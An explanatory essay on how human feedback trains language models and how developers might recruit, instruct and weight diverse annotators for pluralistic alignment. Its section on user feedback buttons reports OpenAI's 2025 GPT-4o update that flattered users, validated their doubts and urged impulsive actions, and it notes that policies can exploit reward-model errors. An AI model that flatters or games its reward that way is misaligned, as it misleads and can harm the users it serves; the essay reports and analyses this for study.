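# Recruiting, motivating and aggregating diverse human feedback for pluralistic AI alignment

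## How human judgments become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers the model has written, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The method became widely known with ChatGPT, and by 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were using it.

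People who compare the same two AI responses often disagree about which is better. This disagreement can be lost when the developer chooses whom to ask, when people have something to gain by misreporting their judgments, and when the developer combines many judgments into one.

Suppose a user writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." A secular reply could offer sympathy and suggest a friend, a bereavement group or a counselor. A religious reply could offer a prayer for the person who died. A general reply could express sympathy and invite the user to say more, without mentioning faith or any particular kind of help. People differ in which of these they would want. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) compared what people expect from answers to everyday ethical questions with what language models write. More religious participants generally expected more references to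 religion, non-religious participants still rated religious perspectives as moderately relevant, and the models often left religion out. Research on comfort doesn't settle which reply is best either. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) lists "I'm praying for you" as a common form of support and notes mixed results on whether such statements lead to good outcomes.

### From a prompt to a trained model

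A language model first learns to continue text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; September 2026 edition) illustrates the limits of this training with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A model that had completed only this stage supplied the name, then continued with an executive order, a convention on new plant varieties and a note on the Gregorian calendar. A model with further training, which developers call post-training, answered in two sentences. Post-training usually begins with instruction tuning, in which the model imitates sample answers to sample questions, followed by the preference stages.

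People recognize acceptable behavior far more easily than they can define it, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. This is the main reason developers ask people to compare answers instead of writing down what a good answer is. The developer collects prompts, has the model write several candidate responses to each, and shows the responses to feedback providers. A feedback provider is anyone whose judgment of outputs goes into training, whether a user or a paid worker; the paid workers are called annotators. Each judgment yields a preference label, a record that somebody judged one response to a prompt better than another.

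When several annotators judge the same pair, the developer has to combine their verdicts. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, counts this as a separate step between collecting the labels and fitting a model to them. Many developers take a majority vote and discard the record of how the annotators split, while others pass on every label.

The labels go to a reward model, usually a copy of the instruction-tuned language model that the developer has altered to output a single number, the score r(y) of a response y. The standard link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the chance that a person prefers y to y′ depend only on the difference between their scores:

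P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any difference into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. To fit the scores, the developer adjusts the reward model until it minimizes a loss summed over all labels, where y⁺ is the response that the annotator preferred and y⁻ the other one:

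L = Σ log(1 + e^(−(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))))

When the model scores one reply 2 points above another, a label that agrees with that ranking adds 0.13 to the loss, and a label that contradicts it adds 2.13. If 60 of 100 annotators prefer the secular reply to the religious one, the loss is smallest when the secular reply scores higher by log(60/40), about 0.41, because σ(0.41) is 60 percent.

Last comes the training of the policy, which is the language model seen as a distribution over responses to each prompt. Write π for the policy, π₀ for the model from which this stage starts, and x for a prompt. The developer looks for the policy that maximizes

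E(r(x, y)) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average score of the responses that the policy writes. The second is a penalty for drift: the KL divergence measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy that chases its scores without limit ends up exploiting its errors. In this notation, which is that of Halpern and colleagues, a larger β means harder pursuit of the score. (Lambert puts β in front of the penalty, so in his book a larger β holds the model closer to its start.)

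If training reaches the exact optimum, the new probability of each response is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr(y)). For the 60–40 split, suppose the starting model is equally likely to write the secular and the religious reply. The trained model then writes them in a ratio of 60 to 40 with β = 1, about 88 to 12 with β = 5, and about 98 to 2 with β = 10. The reward model represents the annotators' split correctly in every case, so the minority's reply nearly disappears only because of harder optimization. Halpern and colleagues note more generally that a small gap in scores can move a great deal of probability when β is large.

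One variant, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference labels, with the same objective. Another, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), has an AI model supply the judgments, usually under a constitution, which is a list of written principles. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes a constitutional version in which the AI judge receives some of the principles and two responses marked A and B. Its probability of answering "A" or "B" becomes the training example for the reward model.

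### How much human preference data still counts

When ChatGPT came out, RLHF was the central part of post-training. Lambert now calls it "just one piece." The newest large piece is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the model's answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution to a math problem.

Published training recipes have changed since 2022. OpenAI's InstructGPT, from that year, used roughly 10,000 examples for instruction tuning, 33,000 prompts with comparisons for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million instruction examples and about a million preference pairs, then finished with a small run on about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek R1 relied mainly on checkable reasoning problems and used preference reward models only in the last stage, alongside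 more reasoning problems. In several of the 2026 recipes that Lambert describes, including those for DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, developers train specialist models for separate domains and then distill them into one.

None of these figures shows how much of the feedback came from people. An AI judge can label a preference pair as easily as a person can, and Lambert describes a broad shift from human to synthetic data. He also notes that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training, so any stated percentage of human feedback for a leading model is a guess.

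The 2026 sources indicate where preferences matter. Lambert divides post-training into instruction tuning, preference tuning and training on checkable tasks. He says RLHF dominates preference tuning, which deals largely with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify. Coyne calls RLHF the dominant method for aligning language models to human goals and values. I see no conflict between the two, since Coyne is writing about alignment and Lambert about all training after pretraining.

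One experiment suggests that human comparisons remain useful even when an AI judge marks responses against a scoring rubric, a list of criteria. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trained models to write a separate rubric for each research question, then tested how often the rubrics picked the report that people had preferred. General rubrics written by humans did little better than chance. Models trained on an AI judge's ratings reached about 61 percent, those trained on human preferences nearly 65 percent, and those trained on both slightly more. The test favored training on human preferences because it measured agreement with people. That is the right measure if the aim is to please people, and adding the AI judge's ratings to human preferences improved it only slightly.

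Human preference data probably make up a smaller part of training than they did in 2022, and they matter most where no program can check the answer, such as in a reply to someone who is grieving.

### One true score

The Bradley–Terry formula contains a single score function, r(y), with no subscript for the person judging, so the same two scores apply to everyone who compares the secular reply with the religious one. If 40 people in 100 choose the lower-scoring reply, the formula models their choices as random error.

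Researchers state this assumption explicitly when they formalize RLHF. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) begins its formal account with one human whose desires fit some reward function, and adds random noise to that human's feedback. Conitzer and colleagues write that RLHF methods assume a ground-truth reward function that human preferences reflect "up to noise." Under this assumption, annotators are interchangeable, and differences between their judgments count as measurement error.

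For many tasks this does no harm. When annotators judge which of two summaries misstates an article, a dissenter has most likely misread something, and averaging over annotators removes the mistake. But suppose two groups of 100 people compare the secular and the religious reply. In the first group, each person is torn and would choose the secular reply six times out of ten. In the second, 60 people always choose the secular reply and 40 always choose the religious one. If each person is asked once, both groups produce about 60 labels for the secular reply and 40 for the religious one, so the fitted lead is 0.41 for both. Yet a chatbot that always gives the secular reply does the first group little harm, while in the second the same 40 people get the reply they don't want every time.

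Even if the assumption is false and raters have different values, the fitting still gives every response a score. That score is a compromise among the raters, so the developer has unintentionally run something close to an election. Under ideal conditions, the scores rank responses by their Borda score, the share of comparisons each would win against a randomly drawn alternative.

### What a pluralistic model would do

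Pluralistic alignment means training AI systems to serve or reflect people with conflicting values, not only an average or a majority. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish three forms, which require quite different replies to the grieving user.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window" in political science, the range of opinions that the public considers acceptable. Here the reply might mention friends, counseling, prayer and clergy, though a list of options may offer little comfort. Someone also has to decide which answers count as reasonable, and a badly chosen range presents fringe views as equal to the others.

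A steerable model adapts faithfully to a stated value or perspective. It would give a Catholic user a Catholic reply and an atheist a secular one. That works if the model knows the user's perspective, but this user wrote only a few words and did not mention any faith. The developer must also choose which perspectives to allow, and a model that adapts to broad labels can give stereotyped replies. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* suggests a middle course in which the model mentions religious support as one possible path or asks whether the user would like it.

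Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would, so if 40 percent of the population would offer a prayer, 40 percent of the replies do. This suits researchers who use a model to simulate survey respondents. It looks much worse for consoling individuals, because an atheist would get a prayer two times in five. Somebody also has to choose the population, and Sorensen and colleagues ask who that would be for a general-purpose chatbot.

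### Selection, incentives and aggregation

Whichever form a developer wants, the labels must first record the disagreement. For example, 60% of a population might prefer the secular reply and 40% the religious one.

Selection can distort the scores before anyone answers. If the developer recruits 90 annotators from the secular side and 10 from the religious side, the secular reply leads by 2.2, compared with 0.41 in a representative sample. The choice of responses matters as much as the choice of people. If the model never writes a religious reply, no annotator can prefer one, and the labels won't show that anyone would have.

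Suppose the developer instead recruits a representative sample, but checks annotators against an answer key that favors the secular reply and drops those who disagree with it too often. Thirty of the 40 religious annotators work out what the key favors and choose the secular reply. This incentive problem again produces a 90 to 10 split in the labels. From the labels alone, the developer cannot tell whether religious people were missing from the pool or were present but hid their opinions. Wider recruitment would fix only the first problem.

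Even when the sample is representative and everyone is candid, the developer still has to combine conflicting judgments. If 60 labels favor one side and 40 favor the other, it must turn them into the behavior of one model. A majority vote discards the 40. A single score reflects them by narrowing the majority's lead, but optimizing hard for that score can nearly erase their influence. The developer could instead keep separate scores for separate groups, or train the model to ask the user a question first. To choose among these methods, the developer has to know whether it collected the labels to check its own judgment, to learn about the public, or to let the public make a decision it was entitled to make.

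## Deciding what the feedback providers are for

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to quote a verse from a popular song, and the verse contains a slur. The developer shows the chatbot's answer to 100 annotators and asks whether it is offensive. Thirty say yes. If the developer wanted them to apply its content policy, and the policy forbids slurs, 70 annotators made a mistake. If it wanted to learn what the public thinks, nobody made a mistake, and the finding is that 30 percent consider the answer offensive. If it had promised to let the annotators decide, a majority has permitted the verse, even if the developer disagrees.

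Coyne calls these roles extension, evidence and authority. A developer has to choose among them before recruiting anyone, because the role determines whom to ask, what to ask them and what to do when they disagree.

Under extension, annotators stand in for a developer who has no time to judge every answer. They try to judge each answer as the developer would, and when their judgment differs from the developer's, the developer has no reason to keep it.

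When feedback serves as evidence, annotators tell the developer something it doesn't already know. This may be a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or what some population believes or prefers. To learn facts, the developer needs people with relevant knowledge. To learn a population's views, it can survey a representative sample or ask people who are good at judging what others think.

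If annotators have authority, the developer has a reason to follow their answers because of who they are, even if it thinks the answers are wrong. A lone crowdworker has no such authority, but Coyne argues that a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative selection of the population and the developer agrees to follow their decisions. He compares such a group to a "mini-legislature." One objection is that annotators can't be independent of a developer that writes the questions and pays them. Coyne replies that governments also set up agencies that then make decisions independently. But these agencies usually have statutory backing, which a company's promise to its annotators usually lacks.

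The table shows what Coyne draws from each role. Gold labels are answers the developer fixes in advance to test annotators.

| Role | Whom to choose | How to word the task | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the developer would; drop those who diverge too far | Point to the developer's rule: "Which best fits company policy?" | Gold labels, or agreement among annotators | Yes or no is usually enough; disagreement counts as noise |
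| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Appeal to what they know: "Given what you know, is this true?" | Agreement among annotators | Yes or no is usually enough |
| Evidence about a population's views | A representative sample, or good judges of what the population thinks | Ask about the population: "Would the community find this offensive?" | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Keep the percentage |
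| Authority | A random, representative group | Put the decision itself: "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Whatever is fair; majority rule is the usual starting point |

Agreement among feedback providers is the wrong check in the last two rows because the public may be divided. If 30 percent of people object to the verse, the people in a representative sample will disagree about it.

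### One question, several wordings

For the song verse, a developer who wants extension would attach its policy and ask, "Under this policy, is the answer offensive?" A developer who wants facts would ask people who speak the dialect a narrower question, such as "Do speakers of this dialect use this word as a slur?"

To learn the population's views, the developer could ask a representative sample, "Do you find this answer offensive?" It could also ask a smaller group, "Would most people find it offensive?" The second approach saves money if people predict each other well, but *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues, 2023) gives reason to doubt that they do. In that study, American Democrats, Republicans and Independents judged YouTube comments on cable news videos, first for themselves and then as they thought the other groups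 would. Democrats and Independents agreed strongly, by the standards of this dataset, about what Republicans would find offensive, but neither group predicted the Republicans' own answers well. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) reports that Republicans in the same data agreed with one another more when predicting other groups' reactions than when reporting their own. People may agree more about a stereotype of a group than the group's members agree with one another, so a developer who used agreement to judge the accuracy of these predictions would have trusted them too much.

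If feedback providers have authority over what the chatbot does, the question becomes "Should the chatbot be able to quote this verse?" People often want to allow comments that they find offensive. Weerasooriya and colleagues also asked annotators whether each comment should be allowed on social media. Of the general political comments that they found offensive, Democrats and Republicans each wanted 23 percent removed, and Independents 17 percent. Removing everything they found offensive would therefore have gone against their wishes about four times in five. These annotators were judging strangers' posts, though, and might hold a company's chatbot to a stricter standard.

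Coyne would judge offensiveness by evidence of a population's views, since he sees no fact beyond the community's standards that could settle it. The developer can learn from this evidence how many people object to the verse, but not how many objections are enough to block it. Somebody still has to choose that threshold, and the choice is again a matter of either extension or authority.

### "Apply our rule" and "tell us your view"

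Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), who label hate speech, had already drawn a similar distinction, between prescriptive and descriptive annotation, in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (NLP is natural language processing). In prescriptive annotation, people set aside their own beliefs and apply one that the guidelines spell out. In descriptive annotation, they give their own views, which the researcher expects to differ.

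Their experiment shows how much the instructions matter. Sixty people in Britain, in three groups of 20, labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. On average, two members gave the same label 74 percent of the time, but chance would have produced about 67 percent. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for this, was therefore only 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Another group applied detailed criteria and reached 94 percent agreement, with a kappa of 0.78. A control group also had to apply criteria but received only a one-sentence definition of hate speech, and its kappa was 0.15.

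The researchers had picked posts that split earlier annotators two to one, so agreement on ordinary posts would probably be higher, but the comparison between groups is still informative. A short definition did not increase agreement, and the posts that divided the control group did not differ systematically from those that divided the first group. A developer who writes one sentence of policy and believes it is getting extension may be collecting personal opinions instead. The kappa of 0.78 shows that people can follow a detailed rule, but it isn't evidence that the rule is good.

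Both approaches are expensive. Writing guidelines requires knowledge of the topic, and they never cover every case, even at the 300 pages that Facebook's moderators were using in 2021. But outsiders can read the rules and dispute them. A descriptive dataset may need dozens or hundreds of annotators per item to represent anyone. Röttger and colleagues cite one toxicity study with 641 annotators but only 15 items.

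Prescriptive annotation corresponds roughly to extension, and descriptive annotation to evidence about a population's views. Neither corresponds to authority, because a descriptive dataset can record that 30 percent of people object without anyone having to act on it. The developer need not write the guidelines for prescriptive annotation. If a public panel writes them, the annotators who apply them extend the panel's judgment.

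### Mixing the roles

Coyne argues that it is inconsistent for a developer to want a public panel that also follows company policy, because the panel's decisions carry weight only because it represents the public independently of the developer's wishes. If the developer picks members who agree with it, trains them on its own worked examples and overrules them when they depart from its policy, it removes the independence that gave the panel its authority.

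Extension and evidence usually conflict as well, since annotators can't aim for both the developer's opinion and the truth when the two differ. They don't conflict when the developer wants to follow the community's standard, because annotators then serve the developer by reporting that standard accurately. Authority and evidence are easier to combine. In an example Coyne borrows from the philosopher David Estlund, people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to be right and because jurors are randomly selected citizens.

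Coyne names three failures that follow from confusing the roles. One is self-defeat, in which parts of the process work against each other. A developer might recruit a cross-section of the public to learn community standards, then dismiss those who disagree with its gold labels. It might also recruit people who experience different kinds of harm, then average away the differences in their answers.

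Fragmentation occurs when the instructions don't tell annotators which role they have. Suppose the developer asks its 100 annotators only, "Is this answer offensive?" Forty take this to mean company policy and all say yes. Another 40 give their own view, and 12 of them say yes. The remaining 20 guess what most people think and say no. The result is a 52 percent majority for "offensive," which matches neither the policy, which forbids the verse outright, nor public opinion, since only 30 percent of people find it offensive. Coyne sees this risk in OpenAI's instruction to InstructGPT annotators to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless," and suggests that such vagueness may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. The hate speech experiment only partly supports him, because annotators with thin instructions did disagree but seem mostly to have used their own views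 rather than split among several standards.

Misattribution occurs when a developer misdescribes the process. A company might announce that the public decided how its chatbot handles slurs, after screening the annotators for agreement with its staff. The annotators then seem responsible for any harm, although the company kept nearly all the control. Of the three failures, this one does the most damage outside the company because it misleads people who cannot inspect the labels.

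Coyne's remedy is to divide the work by question and give each part its own process. The developer would set the chatbot's tone, people with evidence about medication doses would decide how it answers questions about them, and a representative body would decide whether it takes a stance on who won the 2020 US election. This costs more than a single process, and the developer still has to decide how much each part counts when they conflict. Coyne admits that his framework doesn't settle those weights. It only shows that someone has to choose them, acting in one of the same three roles.

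### Whether to seek diversity at all

The case for diverse annotators depends on their role. If they only extend the developer's judgment, it doesn't matter whether they resemble the public. If they provide evidence about a population's views, they should be representative, with groups appearing in roughly their true proportions. If they provide evidence about harm, Coyne thinks the range of people matters more than the proportions, since those exposed to a harm may be the only ones who notice it. Representative sampling may not capture that range, since a random panel of 100 has about a 13 percent chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2 percent of the population.

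The philosophers González Barman, Lohse and de Regt make a broader case for diverse feedback in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* Their epistemic argument is that people in different social positions notice different things, and that blind spots often show up only when someone compares points of view. Primatologists, for example, long explained social hierarchies through the behavior of males, and the bias became apparent only when more women entered the field. Their ethical argument is that a model trained on a narrow group's feedback can perpetuate existing biases and inequalities. They look for balance across the whole group of annotators rather than in each one, so a developer could ask some to judge as conservatives and others as liberals.

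The epistemic argument is weaker for ordinary annotation than for science. Primatologists read and criticized each other's work, whereas an annotator usually chooses between two responses and never hears from anyone who chose differently. González Barman and colleagues propose discussion rounds in which annotators revise their judgments, which would make annotation more like science. Without such rounds, their argument supports collecting different views but gives little reason to think the average of those views is correct. They also acknowledge that a more varied pool of annotators may know less about specialized subjects.

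One argument for limiting annotators' influence is that the developer is responsible for the product. Coyne grants that companies have an interest in how their models talk to users, and notes that extension, in which annotators apply the designers' own judgments, makes clear who is responsible when a model does harm. But he also points out that extension lets a few designers decide for everyone else. Accountability is a better argument against handing over decisions than against consulting a wide range of people. A developer can ask the public about slurs and still take full responsibility for the policy it adopts.

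### Preferences that should not count

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, object to using people's preferences as the target of alignment at all. They point out that users ask for accuracy and honesty but give better ratings to answers that agree with them. Some widely held values are also harmful, such as the belief, held by about 30 percent of adults worldwide, that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. Kazeev and Phan therefore want models, as a fixed minimum, to aim for competence while staying accurate, honest and lawful. Beyond that, they accept considerable pluralism, in language and manners and in real trade-offs such as individual ambition against family duty.

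Some of their survey evidence doesn't show what people value. They report that roughly nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt say people commonly get jobs through personal connections, but someone who hates the practice could give that answer. Their finding that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon call taking a bribe at work "never justifiable" is better evidence of people's values.

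The proposed floor also fails to exclude some of the views that motivate it. Kazeev and Phan count more than 130 jurisdictions where physical punishment of children at home is lawful. A model bound by accuracy must report that this punishment harms children, but a parent can accept the finding and still think the punishment justified. Kazeev and Phan use "lawfulness" mainly to mean that rules should apply predictably and equally to everyone, and a cruel rule can meet that test.

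A minimum standard of human rights deals with such cases more directly. González Barman and colleagues suggest starting from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which many countries already accept, at least formally. They concede that its interpretation is controversial. Two governments can endorse the Declaration but disagree about whether it protects same-sex couples, so someone has to interpret it before an annotator can apply it.

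Kazeev and Phan respond to the objection that their floor is itself a Western product. They grant that it comes from a tradition, but argue that each part is judged by something other than popularity: accuracy by reality, competence by results, honesty by what the model itself represents as true, and lawfulness by how evenly rules are applied. This reply is convincing for accuracy but less so for competence, because people disagree about which results matter. An educational plan could aim at earnings or at autonomy, and Kazeev and Phan themselves leave that choice to the user or to legitimate disagreement.

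The two proposals also differ over who should set the limits. González Barman and colleagues want a panel of people with varied backgrounds and values to write the annotators' instructions and handle disputes about them. Because the panel might include racists or sexists, they would make it subject to a human-rights framework, but this leaves open who selects the panel and who has the last word on the framework. Kazeev and Phan would publish each version of the floor with its reasons, so that affected communities, researchers and regulators could challenge it, though these groups would not have the power to decide. A developer who adopts this plan is still practicing extension and should say so.

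Whoever sets the floor, the developer can enforce it by rejecting particular answers or by removing the people who give them. Removing people can also change the results on other questions. Suppose a screening question about physical punishment removes 15 of the 30 annotators who found the song verse offensive and 7 of the other 70. The share who object to the verse then falls from 30 to 19 percent.

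## Recruiting people who differ, and giving them responses that differ

A screening question removes people whom the developer has already found. Many others never reach it because they don't know of the company that supplies the annotators, can't follow instructions in English, lack a required degree or give up on the software. Those who do take part may then see responses that hardly differ.

### How recruitment narrows the pool

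Developers often hire annotators through a vendor, a company that keeps a pool of workers and manages their pay. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team led by researchers at Meta tried to hire a varied group this way. The team wanted annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India who matched each country's generative AI users in age, gender and education, and its whole population in ethnicity. The vendor could usually invite the right mix of people, but a different mix finished the work.

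In India, 69 percent of the annotators were men. People over 55 struggled with the annotation software, needed live help by video call, and often submitted work late or incomplete. Everyone had to know some English, even to judge responses in Hindi or Portuguese, because the instructions were in English and the vendor's staff checked written explanations in English. Crowdworkers already tend to be more educated than the public, and the language rule probably widened the gap outside the United States.

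The team then recruited a second wave from the groups it had missed, and picked out a subset of annotators in each country that was balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. In the US, balancing barely changed the mix of education levels. In the full sample, 8 percent of annotators had at most finished secondary school and 42 percent had at least some graduate education, compared with 9 and 41 percent in the balanced subset. The balanced subset also leaned slightly further left. Left-leaning annotators outnumbered right-leaning ones by 32.8 to 16.8 percent in the full sample and by 33.7 to 14.5 percent in the balanced one. The team had recorded political orientation but hadn't tried to match it.

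Some tasks call for expertise, which narrows the pool further. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons, required annotators to have a relevant degree to judge science questions, work experience in software engineering to judge code, and fluency to judge other languages. Wang and colleagues also note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, directly or through vendors, even though they could have used their own models, the strongest available, as judges. AI judges had therefore not ended the demand for paid experts, though this doesn't show how fast that demand was growing.

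Experts usually cost more to recruit, and Meta's vendor set hourly rates between $28 and $90 according to country and education level. The higher rates may be worth paying when the question is whether a piece of code works. A chemistry degree is a good reason to trust someone's judgment about a reaction, but it doesn't make their view of how to comfort a widow preferable to anyone else's.

Recruiting a wide range of people doesn't guarantee that the data will contain a wide range of opinions. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions worked on HelpSteer3-Preference. Three to five of them judged each comparison, and the researchers kept the three verdicts that agreed most. If those three were still far apart, they dropped the comparison, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that someone had missed something. This suits a dataset about code and science, but it removes much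 of what a pool from 77 countries could have added on questions about values. The vendor may also affect the verdicts. Annotators from Scale AI, who judged the general, science and code questions, mostly gave firm verdicts, while those from Translated, who judged the other languages, hedged more. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained people differently, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier.

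### Users who press the feedback buttons

A developer with millions of users can collect judgments without hiring anyone. Many chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and the people who press them are asking about their own problems, which no vendor can arrange. But rating is optional, so the ratings come from users who felt strongly enough to press a button.

Suppose 30 percent of users enjoy flattery and 70 percent dislike it. If 4 percent of those who enjoy it press thumbs-up, and 1 percent of those who dislike it press thumbs-down, then 10,000 users produce 120 thumbs-up and 70 thumbs-down. About 63 percent of the ratings for flattering answers are positive, even though most users dislike flattery.

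OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which user ratings helped make a model worse. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions two days after the release and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

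The GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

Before the release, a few expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The other evaluations looked good, and so did the results of an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. OpenAI trusted the users' approval over the testers' doubts and later called this the wrong decision.

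Self-selection probably explains only part of what happened. The update also did well in A/B tests, which drew on usage patterns and side-by-side preferences as well as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Many users seem to have liked agreeable answers when they read them, so a random sample of users asked the same question might have approved too. Wider recruitment would not have solved that unless OpenAI also asked a different question, such as whether the advice still looked good a week later. It is also unclear how much harm the ratings did by themselves, because the same update changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI did not separate the effects.

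Afterwards the company promised to treat behavior problems as reasons to block a release and to give more weight to its testers' impressions. It also planned an optional early test for users who want to give direct feedback, though these volunteers will also be self-selected.

### Representative panels and diverse panels

A representative panel includes groups in roughly their true proportions, which suits questions about public opinion. A random sample of 1,000 Americans is representative, for example, but will include very few Sikhs. The search for possible harms calls for a diverse panel, which includes a wide range of people in whatever proportions. A panel with 100 members from each of ten religions is diverse, though it doesn't match the population of any country.

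A small random panel may miss a minority group entirely. If a group makes up 5 percent of the population, a random panel of 40, about the size of the team that labeled data for InstructGPT, will contain two of its members on average. But the chance that it contains none is 0.95^40, or 13 percent, and the chance that it contains at most one is 40 percent. The developer would need a panel of 90 to bring the chance of missing the group down to 1 percent. Reserving two of the 40 places for the group would cost less than recruiting 50 more people.

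If a group is present but too small, the developer can count its answers more heavily. Suppose a group makes up 20 percent of the population but only 5 percent of a panel of 1,000. Each of its 50 members then gets a weight of 20/5, or 4, and each of the other 950 people gets 80/95, or 0.84. The weighted percentages now match the population, but they are less precise, because a few people have a large influence on the result. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, where w is the weight of each person:

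n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

The weights add up to 1,000, and their squares add up to 50 × 16 + 950 × 0.71, or about 1,474. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000,000 / 1,474, or about 680, so the developer learned as much about the population from the 1,000 people it paid as it would have from a random sample of about 680.

Weighting can't add information about a group. With 50 members, a result such as "half of them prefer the religious reply" has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, whatever weight each person carries. Weighting can also amplify a bias. If the only people over 55 on a panel are those who could manage the software, weighting their answers more heavily gives unusually technical older people more influence.

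Recruiting extra members of the group works better. If they make up half the panel, each of them gets a weight of 0.4 and everyone else gets 1.6. The effective sample size for the whole population is then about 735, compared with 680 for the panel with too few group members, and the developer can now learn about the group from 500 people. The weighted results are representative even though the panel isn't, provided that the people who joined resemble those who didn't.

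All of this assumes that the developer has decided which population the panel should represent. Meta's targets described people who already use generative AI. That makes sense for a product team, but it leaves out people whom the answers affect indirectly, such as the mother in "Help me talk to my mom," one of the prompts in Meta's study. If few older people use chatbots because the answers don't suit them, a panel that matches current users will keep their numbers low.

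### Which differences to recruit on

Demographic categories are the easiest to use because vendors already record them and a census usually supplies the targets. However, India, France and Italy publish little or no data on ethnicity, so Meta's team had to use substitutes such as immigration status. Demographics also affect people's judgments. In *A Sociotechnical Perspective on Aligning AI with Pluralistic Human Values*, Ali, Kocak and colleagues (2025) report that demographics and political ideology shaped the 27,375 ratings they collected from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany on qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness.

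But a difference between group averages may be of little help in predicting what an individual prefers. Suppose 60 percent of women and 50 percent of men prefer the first of two replies, and the panel is half women. Someone who guesses that everyone prefers the first reply will be right 55 percent of the time. Knowing each person's gender wouldn't improve their accuracy, because the best guess for women is still the first reply, and either guess is right for half the men.

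*What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) tested how well a language model could guess whether people would agree with various statements, with and without information about each person. Adding demographics raised the model's score from 50.1 to 57.5 out of 100 on politics and from 50.0 to 63.1 on religion, but only from 49.6 to 50.5 on miscellaneous topics. Preferences between two chatbot answers may be harder to predict than beliefs, since people also care about length, tone and clarity.

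In a smaller study, *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025), 57 people chose between an AI's original answer and a version rewritten to reduce harm. Native speakers of South Asian languages were half as likely as native English speakers to prefer the rewritten version, but the researchers found no statistically significant evidence that location, language or experience influenced the overall preference. The sample is too small to rule out a substantial effect.

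In the largest study, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about chatbot responses. People within each country differed a great deal, but the spread of preferences was similar from country to country. The researchers suspect this is because their prompts were everyday requests, such as for toasts and travel tips. The World Values Survey, which does find large differences between countries, has questions about God, abortion and national pride. A developer can't assume that recruiting in more countries will by itself bring in more varied preferences about ordinary chatbot answers.

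Developers could also recruit people based on their earlier judgments instead of their demographics. *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) cites work by Orlikowski and colleagues in which an annotator's past judgments predicted new ones far better than demographics did. But in the study of beliefs, a person's other beliefs were about as useful as their demographics, and using both helped only slightly more. This is probably because past judgments help most when they concern the same kind of question. A developer could therefore ask applicants to judge a few test comparisons and hire people who answer differently from one another. This is an easy way to find disagreement, but applicants may learn which answers get them hired. The resulting panel also wouldn't show how common each view is, and would be a poor choice for making decisions on the public's behalf.

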